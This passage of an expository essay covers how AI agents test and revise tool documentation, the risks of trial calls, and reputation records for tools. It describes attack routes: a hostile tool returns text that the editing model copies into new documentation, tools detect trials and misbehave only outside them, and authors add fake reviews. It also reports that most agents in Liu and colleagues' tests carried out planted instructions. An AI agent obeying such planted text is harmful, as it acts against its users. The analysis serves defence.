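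*DOCSCHISEL* reports a larger gain from revising documentation after failed tasks. On 74 tools, the revisions nearly doubled the agents' success rate on average. They took 12.65 minutes per tool, so revising 50 tools one at a time would take about ten and a half hours. An operator would also need test requests with known answers.

Researchers disagree about whether one improved description can serve every agent. Qu and colleagues found that documentation revised for one model also helped others. In *DOCSCHISEL*, however, 12 of the 17 kinds of information in a description helped some models and hurt others. For example, marking which parameters were optional helped GPT-4o and GLM-5 but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 7.5 points. Perhaps correcting an error helps every model, while the best amount of detail depends on the model. If so, a registry could correct descriptions for everyone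 and let each operator choose how much detail to include.

Developers can also train a model to test tools. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) has a stronger model produce examples in which it tries out tools and corrects its own mistakes. The model being trained learns from these examples to make trial calls before starting the user's task.

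### When a trial does harm

Testing a tool by calling it can have real effects. Looking up an actor's birthday is harmless, but trying out an email tool may send an email. Shi and colleagues found an order-placing tool that skips the approval step its description promises, so an agent that tested it with an ordinary call could buy shares unintentionally.

The gains were therefore measured under favourable conditions. Hallinan and colleagues' tasks included checking the weather, playing chess and searching a fixed collection of documents, where a failed trial uses up little more than time and tokens. An agent can't safely extend the method to other tools by trying only those labelled read-only, because that label is part of the documentation it is testing.

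Operators can reduce the risk by running a local tool in an isolated environment with dummy files, or by using a test account for a remote service. The isolated environment can also reveal effects that don't appear in the tool's reply. For example, an operator could plant a fake secret, as Shaikh and Montaruli did in their attack tests, and watch for any connection that sends it out. But this test can't show what a remote server does with a file it is meant to receive.

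Rare misbehaviour is another problem. Suppose a tool misbehaves at random in 1% of calls. The number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298
```

No number of trials is enough if the tool can detect a trial and work correctly until it ends. Learning from real tasks, as ToolObserver does, makes trials harder to detect because there is no separate test period, but the user then suffers the consequences of anything that goes wrong.

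Trials could also let an attacker plant text in the documentation. The editing model reads what the tool returns, so a hostile tool could return a sentence that the model copies into the new description. The agent would then read that sentence in documentation that its own operator's software wrote.

### Which signals are costly to fake?

A tool's author can easily praise it or create a new signing key. An established company's signature is much harder to fake, because an attacker would have to steal the key or persuade the company to sign. But a signature only helps the agent if the company has earned its reputation, so there has to be a record of how its tools have performed.

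Faghih and colleagues propose giving agents a record of each tool's past performance, which would let them check the tool's description before relying on it. The record has to reach the agent separately from the description, because tool developers would write their own records if they could.

The earlier example with ten tools gives an idea of what such a record could be worth. Suppose each report from a past user measures a tool's quality with an error variance of 4, which makes a single report much less reliable than an honest description. Averaging n independent reports reduces the variance to 4/n, and the average quality of the tool with the best record is

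```
1.54 / √(1 + 4/n)
```

With four reports per tool, this is 1.09, the same as for an agent that chooses by honest descriptions. With forty reports, it is 1.47, close to the 1.54 for an agent that could see true quality.

Fake reports would spoil this. The best of the ten records would show an average score of about 1.61. If an average tool had forty honest reports, its author could match that score by adding 47 fake ones, each with a score of 3. If reports are free, a short program could submit them. A registry could accept reports only from users who had paid for a call, but an author who pays to use her own tool gets most of the money back, so each fake report would cost her only the registry's commission. Requiring reports to come from established customers would cost her more, but would also shut out honest new users.

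Even when users report honestly, a tool's record reflects only what they notice. If an agent finishes the user's task while also carrying out a planted instruction, as most did in Liu and colleagues' tests, the user will probably give the poisoned tool a good rating.

An author could build a good record with an honest tool and then change it. To deter this, the registry could tie each record to the hash of one description and, where the code is public, one version of the code. Any change would start a new record, so an author who made the switch would lose the reputation she had built. But an honest author would also lose hers whenever she corrected a mistake in her documentation, which would give her a reason to leave the mistake there.
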